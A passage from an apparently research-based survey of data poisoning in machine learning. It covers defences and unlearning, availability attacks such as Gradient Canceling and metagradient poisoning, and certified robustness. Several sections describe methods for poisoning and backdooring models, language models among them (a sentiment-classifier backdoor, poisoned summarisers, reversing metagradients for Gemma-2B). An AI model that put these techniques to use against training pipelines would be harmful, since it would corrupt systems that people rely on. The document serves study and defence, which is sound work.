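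Yang and colleagues compared these defences on the same datasets, poisoned by gradient matching with pixel changes of up to 8. They trained for 40 epochs as well as the usual 200, because some defences were too slow for the longer run.

| Defence | Success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | Not tested | Not tested |
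| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 11% | 90.9% |
| Clipping and noise | 2% | 70.3% | 2% | 80.7% |
| Adversarial poisoning, middle setting | 1% | 90.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| EPIC, 10% medoids | 2.7% | 90.9% | 2.3% | 92.5% |

EPIC and adversarial poisoning gave similar protection for a similar loss of accuracy. The 40-epoch run took 15 minutes with no defence, 22 minutes with EPIC and about two hours with adversarial poisoning. When the attacker could change pixels by up to 16, the attack succeeded 90% of the time with no defence and 10% of the time with either defence at these settings.

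The poison behind the table came from public datasets that the developers of gradient matching made without these defences in mind. Yang and colleagues made the poison with larger pixel changes themselves, but they too used ordinary gradient matching. The figures therefore measure how well the defences work against an attacker who does not expect them. Given the experience with the five common filters, it would be unwise to assume that they hold against one who does.

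Without a defense, the success rate nearly doubled when training went from 40 epochs to 200, but He and colleagues had suggested that gradient matching did worse in their experiments because they trained for longer. The two papers used different poison and training settings, and the effect of longer training is unclear.

### Removing poison after training

A defender may discover the poison only after the model is in use. Removing the poison and retraining from scratch undoes the attack completely if the defender has found all the poison, but this can be very expensive. *Machine unlearning* aims for the same result by adjusting the trained model. Many unlearning methods were developed for privacy law, which can require a company to delete a person's data.

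One common method is gradient ascent, in which the learner takes steps that raise the loss on the unwanted examples. In the one-parameter model, where the poison has moved w from 1 to 1.05, one such step with η = 0.1 takes w to 0.555, far past the correct value. With η = 0.01, one step takes w to 1.0005, which is nearly correct, but a second step would overshoot. The method has no rule for when to stop. A further problem in deep networks is that the ascent uses gradients at the final parameters, whereas the poison acted through gradients throughout training.

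In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models. They made the task as easy as possible by giving each method the exact set of poisoned training examples. The attacks included an indiscriminate attack on image classifiers, gradient matching, and a backdoor in a language model that classifies sentiment.

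They also devised a more sensitive test. They added random noise ξ to some training images, with a standard deviation of s for each pixel value, and kept a record of it. After unlearning, they took the clean original of each image, computed the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to its pixels, and calculated

⟨g, ξ⟩ / (s‖g‖)

If a model has never been exposed to the noise, these scores have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The mean is above zero if training left a trace of the noise. The noise hardly affects test accuracy, so a defender who checked only accuracy would miss the trace. Earlier tests of unlearning often required hundreds of extra models, while this one needs a single training run.

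None of the eight unlearning methods removed the effects of all the attacks, even with a generous computing budget, and a method that worked on one task could fail on another. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning is not yet "ready for prime time" and has limited benefits over retraining. The three conventional attacks were not designed to resist unlearning, so an adaptive attacker should do at least as well.

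Defenders rarely know every poison point, and then retraining can fail too. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1% of the data, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm because the remaining 0.2% of the dataset was enough to cause it. Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method, shrinks the parameters that matter much more to the flagged examples than to the rest of the data. It did better than retraining, but only on a simple backdoor, which it removed when the defender knew just 10% of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) developed a version that is less sensitive to outliers and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 percentage points.

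Attackers can also exploit unlearning. Some methods estimate how far the adjusted model may be from a retrained one, and retrain in full if the estimated error gets too large. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld made poisoned data whose deletion raises this error. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that the defender then has to retrain more often and loses the reduction in computation that unlearning was meant to provide. *Machine Unlearning* (2024), another survey, describes an attacker who adds camouflage points that cancel the effect of the poison. The model behaves normally until it unlearns the camouflage, and then misclassifies the target.

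### Starting from a few known poisons

Recent work has put more effort into finding the poison. SAGE, the method of Han and colleagues, assumes that an expert has verified a few training images, including some confirmed poison. For CIFAR-10 they used 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on a different dataset, CIFAR-100, turns every image into features. The score of a training image i is then a weighted average over the verified images j:

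score(i) = Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j)) vⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sim(i, j))

Here sim is the cosine similarity of the features, v is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, and τ sets how heavily the score weights the most similar images. The defender removes any image with a score of at least one half. Because the verified set has ten times as many clean images as poisons, an image has to resemble the poisons very closely to reach that score.

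SAGE found an average of at least 480 of the 500 poison images in every test of feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching on CIFAR-10. It removed less than 2% of the training data and kept attack success between 0% and 5%. Accuracy after training from scratch was about five percentage points lower than without a defence. Accuracy fell by a similar amount with Deep k-NN, which removed only about 200 images, so the missing data probably do not explain most of the drop. SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors, lowering their success from around 90% to between 13% and 46%.

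The two confirmed poisons are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisons of this kind. If 1% of a dataset is poison and inspectors catch 14% of the poisons they see, they would have to examine about 1,400 randomly chosen images to find two. That may be practical after an incident, when inspectors know where to look. SAGE has not been tested against an adaptive attack. Han and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the poison images less alike, which would weaken them somewhat, and leave the test to future work.

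*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* combines detection with gradient ascent for language models that summarise documents. The defender checks the 20% of training examples with the most influence for signs of manipulation, such as a summary whose sentiment is the opposite of the document's. The model then unlearns the flagged examples in at most 50 small steps, stopping early if the quality of its summaries drops too far. The paper also tested adaptive attacks. When the attacker spread the poison evenly over examples with high, medium and low influence, the share of poison detected fell from 90% to 74%.

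It is less clear how well the model recovered. Recovery under adaptive attack was 89% to 91% in the detailed results, almost the same as under ordinary attack, but 78% to 82% in the paper's introduction. The method's efficiency is also doubtful. According to the introduction, it is four to six times more efficient than retraining, but in the main comparison unlearning took 14 minutes and undid 85% of the poisoned behaviour, while retraining took 18 minutes and undid all of it.

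## 2021–2025: lowering a deep network's overall accuracy

Most of the attacks on deep networks so far target one chosen input or inputs that carry a trigger. Lowering a network's overall accuracy is harder the less of the training data the attacker controls. An attacker who can slightly alter nearly every training image can make the data almost useless for training, but attackers who controlled only a few per cent of the data did little damage until 2023. Papers often call both kinds of attack "availability attacks", although they need different methods.

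### Altering almost every image

The person who alters nearly every image is usually the owner of the data. A photographer may want people to see pictures online without training models on them, and can add faint noise to each picture before posting it. Huang, Ma and colleagues named the results *unlearnable examples* in a 2021 paper. Their noise is *error-minimising*, which means that it makes the training images easier to classify. The owner looks for the noise δ on each image x, with label y, that solves

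minimise the sum of ℓ(θ, x + δ, y) over both θ and every δ,

with each δ too small to notice. The noise becomes such a reliable clue to the label that a network trained on the images learns the noise and little else.

A linear model with two features shows the effect. The first feature is real and matches the correct label, +1 or −1, for 90% of images. The second is the owner's noise, which matches the label on every training image and is 0 on ordinary images. With a squared loss, the model fits the training data perfectly by giving the noise a weight of 1 and the real feature a weight of 0. Its score on ordinary images is then always 0, so it cannot distinguish the two labels.

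Now suppose that 1% of the training images have no added noise. The best weight on the real feature rises from 0 to about 0.02. On ordinary images, even this small weight decides the sign of the score, so the model is again right 90% of the time. A deep network would need enough clean images to learn the real features, but the example shows why this method depends on adding noise to nearly all of the data.

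Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues used the opposite kind of noise in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021). They altered images so that an already trained network would misclassify them, as in an evasion attack, and then used those images as training data with their original labels. If the noise gives pictures of dogs the features that a network associates with cats, a new network trained on these pictures learns to classify those features as "dog" and then mislabels real cats.

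Adversarial training weakens this protection, because a network trained on deliberately altered inputs cannot rely on faint patterns. *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, by Fu, He and colleagues, responds with noise designed to survive such training. Any processing that erases the noise but leaves the picture recognisable should also weaken the protection. The owner is at a disadvantage because they can't change a photograph once somebody has copied it, while the copier can wait for a better countermeasure. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite critics who say the approach offers "a false sense of security".

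They also point out that unlearnable examples are unrealistic as an attack on somebody else's model, because altering all of a victim's training data normally requires breaking into the victim's database. An outsider can usually only add some examples to a clean set.

### A game between attacker and learner

Deep networks seemed to tolerate such additions well. When Lu and colleagues added one wrongly labelled digit for every clean one, the accuracy of two neural networks fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also found that two older attacks, including back-gradient optimisation, weakened as the training set grew, even with the share of poison fixed at 3%. The small training sets in early experiments had therefore made those attacks look stronger than they were.

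Lu and colleagues treated poisoning as a *Stackelberg game*, a model from economics in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The attacker leads by choosing the poison, and the learner responds by training on it. This is the usual bilevel problem, but it suggests a way to solve it, which is to let the two players improve together:

1. The learner takes 20 steps of ordinary gradient descent on the clean data and the current poison.
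2. The attacker estimates how the loss on held-out images would change with the poison, using the implicit derivative at the learner's current parameters.
3. The attacker takes one step that raises this loss, and the cycle repeats.

The method is called total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). The implicit derivative is only approximate here, but using it means the attacker doesn't have to simulate a complete training run for every change to the poison.

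Their other improvement was to train a second network that takes a clean image and its label and produces a poisoned version, instead of directly adjusting the pixels of one poison image at a time. The attack's running time therefore does not grow with the number of poison images. Before the attack, the second network learns to reproduce its input, so the poison starts out looking like clean data and keeps its correct label.

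The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the attacker adds 3 poison images for every 100 clean ones.

| Victim | Clean accuracy | Back-gradient optimisation | TGDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.4% | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Three-layer network, digits | 98.0% | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.1% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | Not tested | 5.5 |

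Back-gradient optimisation took 2,153 hours on the convolutional network, while TGDA took 75. MetaPoison, adapted to lower overall accuracy, reduced the ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

These attackers knew the training data, the model and the training procedure. When the attacker had to use a surrogate model, poison made against the convolutional network damaged all three digit classifiers, but poison made against either of the simpler models did much less damage to the other two.

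TGDA was a clear improvement, but it lowered accuracy by only 1 to 6 points. Either the attacks were still poorly optimised, or a small amount of poison cannot do much more damage.

### Choosing a bad model first

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, began by comparing data poisoning with direct changes to a model's parameters. TGDA had changed the parameters of the convolutional digit classifier by 74% of their size and lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. An attacker who could overwrite the parameters directly could lower its accuracy by 24.8 points while changing them by at most 50%. Much worse models therefore exist close to the clean one, and the attacker has to make training end at one of them.

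Their attack, *Gradient Canceling*, starts from such a bad model, with parameters θ. Let g_clean be the average gradient on the clean data at θ, g_poison the average gradient on the poison at the same θ, and r the number of poison points divided by the number of clean ones. Gradient descent stops where the total gradient is zero, so the attacker wants

g_clean + r · g_poison = 0

The attacker keeps θ fixed and adjusts the poison's pixels to make the left-hand side as short as possible, which requires no simulated training. Gradient matching also compares gradients but aligns only their directions, whereas Gradient Canceling also requires the poison to have the right total strength.

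The one-parameter model from earlier illustrates the condition. With 99 clean points at x = 1, y = 1, the average clean gradient at the attacker's target of w = 1.5 is 0.5. A single poison point has r = 1/99 and needs a gradient of −49.5, which gives y = 51. Eleven poison points have r = 1/9 and need gradients of −4.5, which gives y = 6. Solving for the best fit gave the same two values of y.

### The threshold

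In that model, a smaller r just requires a more extreme y. If the attacker can set y to any value, one poison point among a million can produce any w. Classifiers usually behave differently because their losses limit a single point's influence.

Take logistic regression with two classes, and write s for the label times the model's score, so that s is positive when the model is right. The loss is log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and the inner product of its gradient with θ is

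−s / (1 + eˢ)

This quantity is never below about −0.278, its value at s ≈ 1.28. Taking the inner product of the canceling condition with θ gives

⟨θ, g_clean⟩ = −r ⟨θ, g_poison⟩ ≤ 0.278 r

The attacker can therefore reach θ only if

r ≥ τ, where τ = ⟨θ, g_clean⟩ / 0.278

If the inner product is negative, τ is zero. Computing τ takes only the clean data and the chosen θ, with no training.

The inequality holds because the bad model gets many clean examples wrong, and these push its parameters towards zero, so the poison has to push them outwards. Only examples that the bad model gets right push outwards, but these have small gradients, and moving them further from the boundary soon makes the gradients smaller still.

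Suppose every clean point has x = 1 and label +1, and the attacker wants a model with θ = −1, which misclassifies them all. Then s = −1 on each clean point, ⟨θ, g_clean⟩ = 0.731, and τ is about 2.6, so the attacker needs about 2.6 poison points for every clean one. A model with θ = −0.1 makes the same wrong predictions with less confidence, and its τ is 0.19. An attacker who wants only wrong answers should therefore aim for a model with low confidence.

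To reach θ = −0.1 with so few points, the attacker has to place each one far outside the clean data, at x = 12.8 with label −1. An attacker who may not go beyond x = 1 needs 1.1 poison points for every clean one, almost six times as many.

For two-class linear models without such a limit, Lu and colleagues prove that poison exists whenever r is above τ. For neural networks, meeting this threshold is necessary but not sufficient. The gradients of all the earlier layers must also cancel, which may be impossible. Even if they do, training may end at a different point with zero gradient.

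### How much damage it did

The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after Lu and colleagues retrained each model from scratch on the clean and poisoned data. "Bad model" is the accuracy lost when the attacker overwrites the parameters directly, a drop the attacker tries to reproduce by poisoning the data.

| Victim | τ | Bad model | r = 0.03 | r = 0.1 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
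| Logistic regression, digits | 1.15 | 70.9 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 0.98 | 24.8 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1.29 | 21.7 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 1.08 | 24.8 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 |

At r = 0.03, the attack lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by more than twice as much as TGDA did, so the earlier attacks had been poorly optimised.

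The threshold gives defenders little reassurance. With r = 0.1, less than a tenth of τ, the attack on logistic regression still did 90% of the bad model's damage. An attacker below the threshold cannot reach one particular θ exactly, but may still get close enough to do harm or reach some other bad model. The values of τ are also estimates, because the formula for two classes predicted the results better than the proven bound for ten classes, which is about four times lower.

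Less confident target models also required less poison in practice. Halving the bad parameters for logistic regression cut τ from 1.15 to 0.54 and raised the accuracy loss at r = 0.03 from 23.0 to 44.1 points.

The same condition applies to unlearnable examples. When the attacker alters the whole training set, no clean gradient remains to cancel, so the poison's own gradient only has to be zero. On this basis, Lu and colleagues interpret the results of Huang, Ma and colleagues as evidence that such attacks do noticeable harm only when a large enough share of the data is altered.

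Many of the poison images had pixel values outside the range of the clean data, so they were not valid images. When Lu and colleagues clipped these values on the handwritten digits, the damage at r = 0.03 fell from 23 points to 11 for logistic regression and from 9.6 to 5.9 for the convolutional network. Sever, the filter that removes outlying gradients, reduced the damage to the convolutional network from 9.6 points to 5.6 without clipping and from 5.9 to 4.4 with it. The attacker also knew the architecture and the clean training data, which Lu and colleagues acknowledge may not be realistic.

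### Turning malicious gradients into images

Gradient Canceling chooses its poison before training. An attacker who can observe the model's training can instead use an idea from research on distributed learning, where a dishonest participant can send the server any list of numbers as its gradient. Researchers have long known that a few such gradients can ruin a model. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, asked whether an attacker who is limited to sending images can do the same damage.

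An attacker cannot choose a gradient freely, because most lists of numbers are not the gradient of any image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, and each value must lie between 0 and 255. The attacker therefore computes the most harmful gradient and searches for images whose average gradient is as close to it as possible. The search method comes from privacy research, where attackers use it to reconstruct private images from their gradients.

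Bouaziz and colleagues tried three malicious gradients. One reverses the direction of the whole batch's gradient, so that training climbs the loss, and another makes the batch's gradient perpendicular to the clean one, so that training stalls. The most effective, called Little Is Enough, is

g_bad = g_average − zσ

Here g_average is the mean gradient on clean examples, σ lists how much each gradient entry normally varies between examples, and z is a number the attacker chooses. The attacker shifts each entry by a modest multiple of its normal variation, so the gradient looks ordinary, but the shifts add up across all the parameters.

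The victim was a small convolutional network that normally reached about 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When poisoned but valid images made up 1% of each batch, ordinary gradient descent diverged in three of four runs. The other two malicious gradients only slowed training slightly at that level. Little Is Enough also got past a defence called Multi-Krum, which keeps only the gradients that lie close to many others. When poison made up 5% of each batch, Multi-Krum accepted 91% of it on average.

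The attack failed to disable networks trained with Adam, which prevents a sudden blow-up by rescaling every step. Even with 20% poisoned data, the best accuracy fell only from 67.1% to 62.1%, although the network took 22 epochs to reach it instead of 4. Malicious gradients sent directly reduced the same network's accuracy to 1%, the level of random guessing, with or without Adam. Poisoned images therefore do less damage than arbitrary gradients, and the use of Adam, a common update rule, accounts for much of the gap.

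The 1% figure is not comparable with the amounts of poison in the previous experiments, because this attacker sees the current parameters at every step and makes new images to match them for every batch. The attacker does not see the clean batch, but estimates its gradient from similar data. Bouaziz and colleagues chose these powers to compare images and gradients on equal terms. They leave it to others to study attackers who must guess the parameters or can make poison only a few times.

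### Replaying the training run

An attacker who used a fixed set of poison and could not observe training still had to guess which parameters training would produce. The direct solution is to apply the chain rule through all of training. Muñoz-González and colleagues had tried this on a small network with an approximate derivative. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, computed this derivative, called the metagradient, exactly for much larger runs.

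The backward pass requires the learner's state at every step, which consists of the parameters and any other values the update rule carries between steps, such as momentum. REPLAY, the method Engstrom and colleagues use, stores a few states and recomputes the others by training forwards again from the nearest saved one, rather than storing every state or running the updates in reverse.

In a run of 16 steps, the attacker trains once and saves the states at steps 0, 4, 8 and 12. To work backwards through the last quarter, the attacker retrains from step 12 and keeps each state, then carries the derivative back through these states and deletes them. The attacker repeats this from steps 8, 4 and 0. For a longer run, REPLAY divides each segment into shorter segments in the same way. The replays must repeat the original run exactly, with the same order of examples, data augmentation and other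 random choices.

If each segment splits into k parts and training takes T steps, REPLAY stores about k log_k T states at a time and does the work of 1 + log_k T training runs to recover them. For T = 4,096, the options include these:

| Method | States stored at once | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 4,096 | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 64 | 128 | 3 |
| REPLAY, k = 16 | 48 | 4 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 24 | 13 |

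If a state takes up one gigabyte, choosing k = 16 cuts storage from four terabytes to 48 gigabytes. The last column understates the total computation, because the attacker must also differentiate through each update, which already contains a gradient. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary backward pass, and it cannot yet use some of the software that speeds up normal training. The attacker must repeat this work for every round of changes to the poison, but one metagradient covers all the poison images.

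### Why the training must be smooth

Maclaurin and colleagues had found that even an exact derivative can be useless if training is chaotic. Engstrom and colleagues had the same problem with standard training routines, where metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

They therefore measured how smoothly the trained parameters respond to the data. They train three times with the same random choices: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. For each parameter, they check whether the second shift moved it the same way as the first. Their score, the *metasmoothness*, is

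Σᵢ dᵢ aᵢ / Σᵢ dᵢ

where aᵢ is +1 if the two movements of parameter i agree in direction and −1 if they disagree, and dᵢ is the distance between its first and last values. Suppose the first shift moves three parameters by 2, 1 and −1, and the second moves them by 1, 2 and 0.5. The first two agree and the third does not. The distances are 3, 3 and 0.5, so the score is (3 + 3 − 0.5)/6.5, or about 0.85. A score near 1 means that a slope measured at one point is likely to remain a good guide a little further on.

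Next they tried changes to the training of a ResNet-9, a nine-layer image network, and looked for combinations with a high score. Several helped:

- making the layers wider;
- moving batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values across each batch, to before the activation function instead of after it;
- replacing max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, with their average;
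- shrinking the network's final outputs by a factor of about ten.

These changes cost little accuracy. Metasmoothness also predicted how far metagradients could raise the validation loss, which is the property an attacker cares about.

### The test on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues gave the learner 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and let the attacker alter 1,000 of them, a poison fraction of 2.5%. The attacker could change the pixels by any amount within the valid range and could change the labels as well, so this was not a clean-label attack. Another 10,000 images served as the validation set, and the attacker never saw the test images. The attack repeats four steps:

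1. Train a new network from random starting parameters, on a newly shuffled training set that contains the current poison.
2. Measure its loss on a batch of validation images.
3. Use REPLAY to find how that loss depends on every value in the poison.
4. Move each value a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and bring any invalid value back into range.

Accuracy on the test images fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches when trained on clean CIFAR-10. This 14-point loss is more than five times the poison fraction. Earlier attackers had struggled to cause a loss even as large as the fraction they controlled.

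The first of the four steps affects what the attacker has to know. Each metagradient is exact for only one set of starting parameters and one order of examples, but the attacker draws new ones every time and measures the damage on the new run. The poison must therefore work on runs with random choices that were not used to compute it. MetaPoison sought the same robustness by averaging over 24 networks and looking two training steps ahead. The metagradient attacker looks ahead to the end of training and gets variety by using a new run each time.

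Gradient Canceling lowered accuracy by less than one point in the same test, which is surprising after the results of 2023.

| Test on CIFAR-10 | Poison | Invalid pixel values allowed? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Canceling, ResNet-18, 2023 | 3 added per 100 clean | Yes | 95.0% to 81.2% |
| Gradient Canceling, ResNet-9, 2025 | 2.5% replaced | No | Fell by less than 1 point |
| Metagradients, smooth ResNet-9 | 2.5% replaced | No | 92% to 78% |
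| Metagradients, standard training | 2.5% replaced | No | 92.8% to 82.6% |

Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to their rule that every poison image must be a valid picture. Such a rule can matter because, as the logistic regression example shows, an attacker with few poison points has to place them far away. But the rule may not explain the whole difference. On handwritten digits, cutting back the invalid values roughly halved the damage from Gradient Canceling, and a similar reduction here would have left an accuracy loss of about 7 points. The two tests also used different networks and training procedures. Replacing images instead of adding them is an unlikely cause, because Lu and colleagues tried both on digits and found almost no difference.

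A real attacker can't make the victim use a smooth training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also trained a standard version of the network on the finished poison. Accuracy still fell by 10.2 points (last row of the table), about 70% of the drop for the smooth version. In effect, the smooth learner served as a surrogate that was easier to differentiate.

This was an easy test of transfer, because the two learners were closely related and the attacker knew the clean training data and the victim's procedure apart from the smoothing changes. Gradient matching was much less successful when the victim used an unfamiliar architecture, a case Engstrom and colleagues did not test. They also did not test the poison against filters, which might detect it easily because the altered images did not have to resemble the originals or keep their labels.

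Memory is no longer the main obstacle to trying the attack on larger models. Engstrom and colleagues also used metagradients to select training data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They fine-tuned only a small set of added parameters and chose examples that would lower the loss on a target task. The model scored 42.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 41.2% when fine-tuned on all the data. A poisoner would reverse the sign of the same derivative, but the derivative is useful only if the fine-tuning procedure is smooth enough. Even to improve the model, the researchers had to tune the learning rate and one of Adam's settings to make the procedure smooth enough.

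## 2017–2026: proofs of how far poisoned training can go

An attack shows that some amount of damage is possible, but a better attack might do more, as Gradient Canceling did a year after TGDA. A *certificate* is a proof that no poisoning within a stated budget can change a given result, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A certificate is a proof that an attacker with a given budget can change a given result only by a limited amount. The budget might be nine added examples or five changed labels, and the result might be the class of one test image or the average loss on clean data. The proof holds only for the training procedure it assumes. Certificates normally also assume a white-box attacker.

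A prediction can be safe even if a method fails to certify it. Finding the worst possible attack is usually too hard, so most methods overestimate its effect. Suppose a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a score, and any poison within the budget leaves a test image's score between 0.2 and 0.4. A method might prove only that the score stays between −0.1 and 0.7. That range is correct but includes negative scores, so the method cannot certify the prediction even though it is safe.

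A method is *sound* if everything it certifies is true, and *complete* if it certifies everything that is true. Most of the methods below are sound but incomplete. A common measure of their results is *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs on which the method proves that the model stays correct. Accuracy under attack cannot fall below this figure, but it may be much higher.

### A limit for filtered data

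In 2017, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved a limit on the damage to a learner with a convex loss that filters its data. With r again standing for the ratio of poison points to clean ones, the learner's total training loss per clean point is

average clean loss + r × average poison loss

Losses are never negative, so the clean loss after training is at most this total. The learner minimises the total, so its value at the trained parameters θ\* is no higher than at any other θ. At that other θ, no poison point can have a higher loss than the worst point the filter accepts. Putting these facts together, for every θ,

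clean loss at θ\* ≤ clean loss at θ + r × (highest loss at θ of any point the filter accepts)

The defender can choose the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest, and a convex loss makes the search manageable.

In the one-parameter model, suppose the earlier filter accepts answers between −1 and 3, and an attacker adds 33 points to the 99 clean ones. At w = 1, the clean loss is zero and the highest possible poison loss is ½ × 2² = 2, so the limit is 2/3. The most harmful poison gives all 33 points an answer of 3, which moves w to 1.5 and raises the clean loss to 0.125. The limit is about five times the actual damage because it includes the poison's own loss. An attacker could almost reach a total loss of 2/3 by splitting the answers between −1 and 3, but w would stay very close to 1.

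The argument holds only if the attacker cannot change the range of data the filter accepts. If the defender estimates the centre of the data from a poisoned training set, the poison can shift that range. The proof also limits only the average damage, so it offers little protection against an attack on one chosen input.

### Letting many models vote

*Partition aggregation*, which Levine and Feizi proposed in 2020, can certify individual predictions for any kind of model. The owner divides the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each poison point is in only one part, so it can corrupt only one model, however the attacker designs it.

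Suppose 100 models vote 60–40 for "dog" over "fish". Each poison point can change at most one vote, so nine can narrow the result only to 51–49, while ten could produce a tie. The prediction is therefore certified against up to nine added points.

The owner must assign each example to a part using only that example, for instance by a fixed calculation on its contents. If the owner cut the dataset into 100 equal blocks, one inserted example would shift others into different blocks and could affect many models. Altering an existing example can still move it from one part to another and change two votes, so the same 60–40 vote is safe against only four altered examples. When the attacker can change only labels, the owner can keep altered examples in the same part by leaving the label out of the calculation.

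The proof guarantees only that the prediction stays the same, and all 60 models could be wrong. Using more parts limits the effect of each poison point but gives each model less data, which tends to make the models less accurate and the votes closer. The method cannot rule out backdoors, because a trigger in the test input reaches every model.

### Limiting the effect of one example

*Differential privacy* was designed to protect the people whose records make up a dataset. It limits how much any one record can affect the result of a calculation, and a poison point is also a record. The learner adds random noise during training, so the same data can produce many different models. For any two datasets A and B that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models, the guarantee is

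P(training on A gives a model in S) ≤ exp(ε) × P(training on B gives a model in S) + δ

Here ε measures privacy leakage and is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes. The small number δ allows for rare failures and is zero in the example below.

Suppose 2% of clean training runs produce a model that misclassifies a chosen target. With ε = 0.1, changing one training example can raise that chance to at most 2.2%, and each further example multiplies the limit by exp(0.1). Changing ten examples can raise the chance to at most 5.4%. At 40 examples the limit is useless because it exceeds 100%.

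The gradient-matching tests on CIFAR-10 used 500 poison images. This limit stays below 100% against that many only if ε is under 0.008. An attack with hundreds of poison images can therefore succeed against differentially private training without contradicting the guarantee.

A smaller ε generally requires more noise, which makes the model less accurate. Clipping and noise lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points in the earlier CIFAR-10 tests. The guarantee also applies to the chance of a bad model over many possible training runs, so the owner cannot use it to determine whether the model now in use is safe.

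### Following every possible training run

Voting and privacy noise both require the owner to train in a special way. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, instead analysed ordinary gradient descent. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, and both limits hold whatever the attacker does within the budget. If the attacker may alter up to n examples in each batch, the method works as follows:

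1. Set both limits of each parameter to its starting value.
2. For every example in the batch, find the lowest and highest value that each entry of its gradient can take, given the current limits on the parameters and the changes the attacker may make.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker alters the n examples that matter most, and find the lowest and highest possible average gradient.
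4. Subtract η times the highest average from the lower limit, and η times the lowest average from the upper limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until training ends, then find the lowest and highest score each class can get on a test input.

The method certifies the prediction if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class.

The simplest way to do step 2 in a network is *interval arithmetic*, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and its input lies between 2 and 3, their product lies between 1.8 and 3.3. The method carries these ranges forward through the layers to the output, then backward to the gradients.

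As an example of a full update, the one-parameter model starts at w = 0 and trains with η = 0.1 on 100 points, all with x = 1 and y = 1. Every batch contains all 100 points, and the attacker may raise or lower one point's y by up to 5. Each clean gradient is 0 − 1 = −1. Changing one y shifts the average gradient by at most 5/100 = 0.05, so the average lies between −1.05 and −0.95, and the first update puts w between 0.095 and 0.105.

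At the second update, the clean gradient lies between −0.905 and −0.895, because w is now a range. With the poison, the average lies between −0.955 and −0.845. The new limits are

lower: 0.095 + 0.1 × 0.845 = 0.1795

upper: 0.105 + 0.1 × 0.955 = 0.2005

For a test input of x = 2, the prediction after two updates must therefore lie between 0.359 and 0.401.

### Why the limits drift apart

The real range after two updates is slightly narrower, from 0.1805 to 0.1995. The difference arises in step 4, which combines the highest w with the gradient of the lowest w, although no real run can have both. In real runs, the gradient pulls a high w back down, so the values of w tend to move closer together. The calculation leaves out this effect, so its limits move apart.

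| Updates | Width of the real range | Width of the calculated range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.159 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.573 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 11.6 |

After 50 updates, the real range is close to its final range of 0.95 to 1.05, but the calculated range is too wide to be useful.

Larger models add other sources of error. Step 3 chooses the worst n examples separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must choose the same n examples for all of them. The ranges also widen with each layer, and they are especially loose for the loss usually used with more than two classes. Sosnin and colleagues therefore often needed larger batches or fewer passes through the data than normal. On handwritten digits, every batch contained all 60,000 images and training lasted three updates.

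The method assumes fixed starting parameters, example order and training settings, which the attacker may know but cannot change. In *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), an extension of the 2024 work, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues note that relaxing these assumptions takes more computation and loosens the limits. They add that an attacker who does not know the order cannot concentrate the poison in one batch. If the poison spreads evenly, a defender could certify a larger total amount, though only with high probability.

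If the attacker can insert any example, that example's gradient can be arbitrarily large, and so can the parameters. To bound both, the learner must clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. In the one-parameter model with κ = 1, the first average gradient then stays between −1 and −0.98 when one of the 100 points is replaced, whatever the new point is. This certificate applies only to a learner that clips in the same way.

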